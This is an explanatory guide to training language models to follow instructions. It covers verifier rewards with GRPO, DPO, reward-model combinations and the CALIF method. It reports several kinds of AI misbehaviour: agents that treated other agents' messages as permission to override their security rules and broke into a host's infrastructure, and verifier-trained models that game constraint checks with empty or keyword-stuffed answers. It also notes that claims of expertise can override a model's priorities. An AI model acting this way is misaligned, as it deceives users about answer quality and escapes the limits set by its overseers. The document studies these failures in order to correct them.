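The first two rows teach the assistant to follow the developer's rule only when there is one. The last row teaches it to put honesty about health above the developer's authority. Without rows like the last, training would reward the assistant for following the system prompt even when that meant deceiving the user.

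### Strict obedience or judgement

One argument for strict obedience is that the assistant may not know the reason for a rule. The clinic may forbid talk of side effects because of a legal duty or a past mistake, and its system prompt needn't explain why. A developer can test a fixed rule before release, but not every exception that the assistant might invent. People can also exploit exceptions. Bolliger and Jäger cite earlier research in which claims of expertise were enough to override a model's order of priority.

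Such false authority can also come from other AI systems. Chen and colleagues describe a recent evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

The argument for letting an assistant use judgement is that nobody can foresee every situation, and that the people who write its rules may not act in the user's interests. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, even though those people may not want that. They also warn that better instruction following makes a model easier to misuse.

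For tone, format and most restrictions on topic, strict obedience seems the better default, because mistakes usually do little harm and a developer can correct a bad rule. Judgement is worth its risks where obedience could cause serious harm. If a user of the clinic's assistant writes that their throat is swelling after a vaccination, the assistant should tell them to call emergency services at once, even though this touches on side effects. Developers can write such exceptions into the labelling guidance and build preference pairs for them, rather than relying on the assistant to work them out.

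Each exception also needs training pairs for cases that resemble it but don't qualify. A user who says their request is urgent and demands a list of side effects has given no sign of an emergency, so the preferred response should still be the referral to a nurse. Without such pairs, the assistant could learn that any claim of urgency cancels the rule.

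## Choosing between preference pairs and rewards computed by programs

Developers can use verifiers to sort responses into preference pairs, as AutoIF does, or they can turn the verifiers' results directly into rewards. The second method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs neither labelled pairs nor a reward model.

### How verifiers train a policy

Most recent projects run RLVR with GRPO, the algorithm that several of the checklist projects used. One step works like this:

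1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. Verifiers check each response against the prompt's constraints, and a formula turns their verdicts into a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

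Suppose that a prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines in at most 50 words that includes the word "antibodies". If the reward is the share of constraints met, a group of four might score as follows:

| Response | At most 50 words | "antibodies" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 words, with the word | Met | Met | 1 | +1.41 |
| 48 words, without it | Met | Missed | 0.5 | 0 |
| 82 words, with it | Missed | Met | 0.5 | 0 |
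| 90 words, without it | Missed | Missed | 0 | −1.41 |

As with checklists, developers differ on partial credit. Pyatkin and colleagues add up a weighted reward for each constraint met. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 only when a response meets every constraint, so the three imperfect responses above would all count as failures.

Ettinger and colleagues also do not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. If 15 of 16 responses pass, the one failure has an advantage of −0.94 without the division and −3.87 with it.

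*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, describes filtering out prompts on which every response passes or every response fails, because these prompts give GRPO no training signal.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 31,751 prompts with up to five constraints each, using the same verifiers for both. For DPO, they sampled responses from five existing models, then paired one that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. They started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one that had only been through SFT and one that had also been through general DPO. The scores use strict scoring:

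| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons. It led by 9 or 10 points on IFEval, whose constraint templates were among those used for training. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, it led by 3.4 points (about ten prompts) with the first starting model and 1.3 points (about four prompts) with the second. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRPO teaches familiar constraints better, but much weaker evidence that it teaches a more general skill.

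The two methods also trained on different responses. GRPO scored 16 responses that the policy generated for each prompt, while DPO used a single pair per prompt, written by other models. Earlier experiments on preference data suggest that pairs generated by the policy might have narrowed the gap. DPO's β was 5, compared with the usual 0.1. That value is normal when the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, but in standard DPO it would keep the policy very close to the reference model.

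### Why hard prompts yield few pairs

Pyatkin and colleagues point out that preference pairs are hard to build because few responses are good enough to be the chosen one. The share that met every constraint was 26% for Qwen-72B, 21% for Llama-3.1-405B, 15% for Tülu-3-70B, 10% for Yi-34B-Chat and 6% for Llama3-8B. Sampling from several models was of limited help because most of them succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Among the fully correct cases, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five.

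A verifier can still reward partial success on a hard prompt. If the prompt has five constraints, a response that meets three gets a higher reward than one that meets two, so the policy can improve. All-or-nothing rewards lose much of this advantage, as they do with long checklists.

A shortage of usable pairs can't explain GRPO's lead in the controlled comparison, since both methods used the same prompts and all of those had a usable pair. It may help explain why the team's main verifier-trained model scored 44.6 on IFBench, 14 points above the GRPO model in the comparison. Both models started from the DPO version of Tülu 3, but the main model trained on a larger set of prompts that did not need a chosen response. The two runs may also have differed in other ways.

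The shortage also arises partly because developers require the chosen response to satisfy every constraint. If they accept responses that miss one, they can get pairs from many more hard prompts. Accepting such responses did little harm in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Which training prompts generalise

For their larger runs, Pyatkin and colleagues attached constraints to requests from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. They wrote 29 new training constraints, separate from IFBench's 58, and combined them with IFEval's 25 templates. They used a list of conflicts to avoid putting incompatible constraints in the same request.

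Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. IFEval scores were consistently lower when the numbers in the training constraints all fell outside the test range, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. A policy trained only on limits of 200 words or more may therefore be less reliable at a limit of 50. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

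IFEval scores fell the most when training left out the whole category of length or keyword constraints, and barely changed when it left out letter case or format.

The team also trained models to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a new constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on ordinary IFBench prompts after training on single prompts, but only 34.7 after training on rewrites. Training on a mixture of both raised the score on ordinary prompts to 54.8 and gave the best score on rewrites, 72.9.

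Training from a base model, one not already trained as an assistant, gave some of the highest IFBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 53.7. These models wrote out their reasoning before answering and had a much larger token allowance, which probably helped with counting. But the Qwen model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general appeal, so it could follow constraints but was not a usable assistant.

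### What verifier training costs

The main model's gains in obedience also came with a loss of general appeal:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| With verifier rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With verifier and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The damage was mostly to the quality of open-ended answers. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1.1 and 2.3 points.

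In one example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also set a minimum of 972 words and required certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem. The verifiers could not penalise this because none of them checked whether the response answered the question.

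### Adding a preference score

To discourage such responses, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model to the verifiers. If *V* is the reward from the verifiers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *V* if *V* ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to this reward model's average score, so another reward model would need a different threshold. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a response that follows the constraint scores 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor, and a response that breaks the constraint scores 0.

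The last row of the table above shows that AlpacaEval fell by 1.9 points instead of 12.2, but the model kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good balance, but losing most of the IFBench gain is a serious drawback for a developer whose users often set unusual constraints. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, against about 2,000 for a typical run, so longer training might have recovered some of the gain.

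*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of the NVIDIA report above, uses a smoother formula. A response that breaks any constraint earns 0. One that meets them all earns

1 + σ(*s*)

where *s* is its reward-model score, rescaled so that the group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An obedient explanation of vaccines one standard deviation above the mean earns 1.73, and one the same distance below earns 1.27. This needs no fixed threshold, and no amount of polish can lift a disobedient response above an obedient one. NVIDIA's team adopted it after finding that verifiers alone would fully reward a badly written summary as long as it stayed within 300 words.

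### Empty answers from frontier models

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in much larger models (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*). They gave frontier models IFBench's requests with and without the added constraints. Verifiers checked whether responses obeyed the constraints, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

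All the models did well when given the request alone. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the largest drops were among the models that obeyed constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation for one request scored 9.33 for quality without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the verifier but scored 2.00 for quality.

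Some loss of quality is unavoidable because IFBench's constraints are often awkward and the judges rated each response against the request alone. For example, a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than an ordinary one. But a response can include five numbers and still give a proper explanation.

Given these results, a high position on Artificial Analysis's IFBench leaderboard doesn't show that a model's answers are useful, because it ranks models on constraint scores alone. The 83.13% that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports on IFBench doesn't show this either.

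### What each stage did for Olmo 3

Ai2 released the model from each training stage of Olmo 3, its family of open models, so the stages can be compared. SFT came first, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) on a mixture of constraints, mathematics, code and general chat. The "Think" models reason before answering, and the "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Model | Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
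|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| | RL | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| Think 32B | SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| | DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| | RL | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| | Longer RL | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | SFT | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| | DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| | RL | 85.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | SFT | 87.7 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
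| | DPO | 87.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| | RL | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

DPO made every model more appealing but barely improved their IFEval scores, and it slightly lowered both constraint scores of the Think models. The preference pairs are a likely reason. For the Think models, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues wanted this large contrast in general ability, and it improved reasoning and code. But they did not use verifiers to label the pairs, so the chosen response could break a constraint that the rejected one met.

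RL then produced most of the gains in constraint following. Extending RL from 750 to 2,300 steps raised Think 32B's IFBench score by another 20 points, but its AlpacaEval score fell back to exactly what it was before DPO.

Ettinger and colleagues report that RL on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and that mixing in chat prompts graded by a judge model prevented the drop. The added prompts prevented it for Think 7B but not for the other models in the table. Yoon and colleagues also compared three matched pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after RL. In every pair, the model after RL met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Mixing in other tasks seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

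DPO was still a useful step before RL. Olmo 3 Think 7B averaged 74.1 across a range of benchmarks with DPO before RL and 71.9 without it, although its IFEval score was about the same (82.3 with DPO and 82.8 without). In the IFBench experiments, the DPO version of Tülu 3 was clearly the better starting point for RL when measured on IFEval. Tülu 3's DPO had already improved its obedience to constraints, unlike Olmo 3's.

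### CALIF: rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues propose a way to protect quality without a judge or a reward model. They start from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and response *y*, the probability of the response given both is proportional to

*p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

Verifiers measure the first factor, the probability that the response meets the constraints, but their rewards leave out the second, the probability of the response given the request alone. A reward that included the second factor would penalise "No. 0 1 2 3 4," because it is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

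To estimate the missing factor, they average the reference model's log-probabilities for the tokens of the response, given only the request. Simply adding a bonus for a high average failed because Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), therefore rewards only a middle range. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, again given the request alone, set a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If *v* is the share of constraints met, the reward is:

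| Average log-probability of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | *v* |
| Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | *v* + 0.1 if *v* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −1.0 for the vaccine prompt. An obedient explanation that averages −1.2 earns 1.1. A string of keywords that averages −5 earns 1.0, and repetitive text that averages −0.6 earns nothing. (If ℓ₀ happens to be the higher of the two, responses up to ℓ₁ keep the verifier reward and the rest earn nothing.)

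GRPO can magnify even a bonus of 0.1. If all eight responses in a group obey and half of them earn the bonus, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half had obeyed and half had failed.

### How well CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. These are the IFBench averages over the five settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging quality from 1 to 10:

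| Training | Constraint score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Verifier rewards | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved less than half of the gain in obedience that verifier rewards did. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with verifier rewards and by 0.28 with CALIF, so many of the extra passes from verifier rewards were poor answers. For example, one prompt asked for definitions of four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The verifier-trained model listed the terms without defining them, while the CALIF model defined each one.

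On three benchmarks that grade responses against detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier rewards did so in 14. CALIF also beat verifier rewards in 41 of the 45. All four exceptions were in format, the category closest to the training constraints.

CALIF raised Qwen3-1.7B's constraint score from 22.2 to 28.8 with a quality of 4.01, while a KL penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98 raised the constraint score only to 23.0. Both bounds were needed to maintain quality, which fell to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper one.

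The team also tried replacing the likelihood check with scores from a larger judge model. For Tülu 3, this gave slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but a lower constraint score (26.9 against 29.8). The results were similar for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. CALIF needs less compute because it reuses the reference model, but it assumes that this model already answers the request well, so it is less suitable for a weak starting model. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that CALIF fixes the frontier models' empty answers.

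### Which stage should come first

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, assign each kind of constraint to the method that suits it. They first use preference training for constraints such as tone, then GRPO with verifiers for those that code can check. Each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, written for versions of the prompt with half of its subjective constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them reversed. If *r*₊ is the implicit reward of the chosen response and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are those of the rejected ones, the loss is

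−log [exp(*r*₊) / (exp(*r*₊) + exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃))]

With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The team compared the split with less selective training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using strict all-constraints accuracy:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| RLVR on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
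| DPO, then RLVR, both on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| Split by type of constraint | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Combining the methods raised IFEval scores more than splitting the constraints did, and the split added about three points on each test. Each result comes from a single run. General chat scores did not fall after training; the MT-Bench score was 7.4 out of 10 before and 7.5 after.

NVIDIA's two reports reach opposite conclusions about whether RLHF or verifier training should come first. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF came first. It raised scores on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, by 18 to 20 points but lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points, and verifier training then recovered the loss. The team tried the reverse order with one of its models and got much worse results. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, verifier training came first, because RLHF now had a negligible effect on instruction-following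 scores and could restore the appeal that responses had lost during verifier training.

The reward model may explain the reversal. The earlier project's reward model produced a single score and gave higher scores to qualities that conflicted with strict constraints. Its report suggested that a stronger, generative reward model, which writes out an assessment, might solve this, and the later project used a generative one. However, the later report attributes the reversal to better fine-tuning data and harder training tasks, and warns that the best order is "not a universal constant".

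### A guide to choosing

| What the developer wants to teach | Most suitable signal |
|---|---|
| Word limits, counts, keywords, letter case, valid formats | Verifiers with GRPO, plus a check on quality |
| Tone, role, audience, subtle standing rules | Preference pairs, or checklist items graded by a judge model |
| A clear, complete answer to the request | Comparisons, through DPO or a reward model |
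| A checkable constraint that the policy almost never meets | Demonstrations first, then prompts with fewer constraints |
| Checkable constraints, without the computing power for RL | DPO on the policy's own responses, sorted by verifiers |

Many prompts belong in more than one row, including the vaccine prompt with its word limit and formal tone.

A sensible default is to start with demonstrations, continue with preference pairs for tone and general quality, and finish with verifiers. Olmo 3 and STAIF use this order, and it gives GRPO a policy that already writes good answers. The verifier stage should include ordinary chat prompts and either a preference score or CALIF's bonus from the beginning. If RLHF comes afterwards, developers should first run a short trial to check that its reward model doesn't undo the gains in obedience.

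Before training, developers can test each verifier by writing the emptiest response that would still pass it. If "Vaccines." earns full marks for a 50-word limit, the policy may well learn to produce it. A minimum length would block that answer but not repeated keywords. During training, developers should therefore also have a judge model rate the responses that pass, based on the request without its constraints. If those ratings fall while the pass rate rises, an earlier checkpoint is probably the better assistant.
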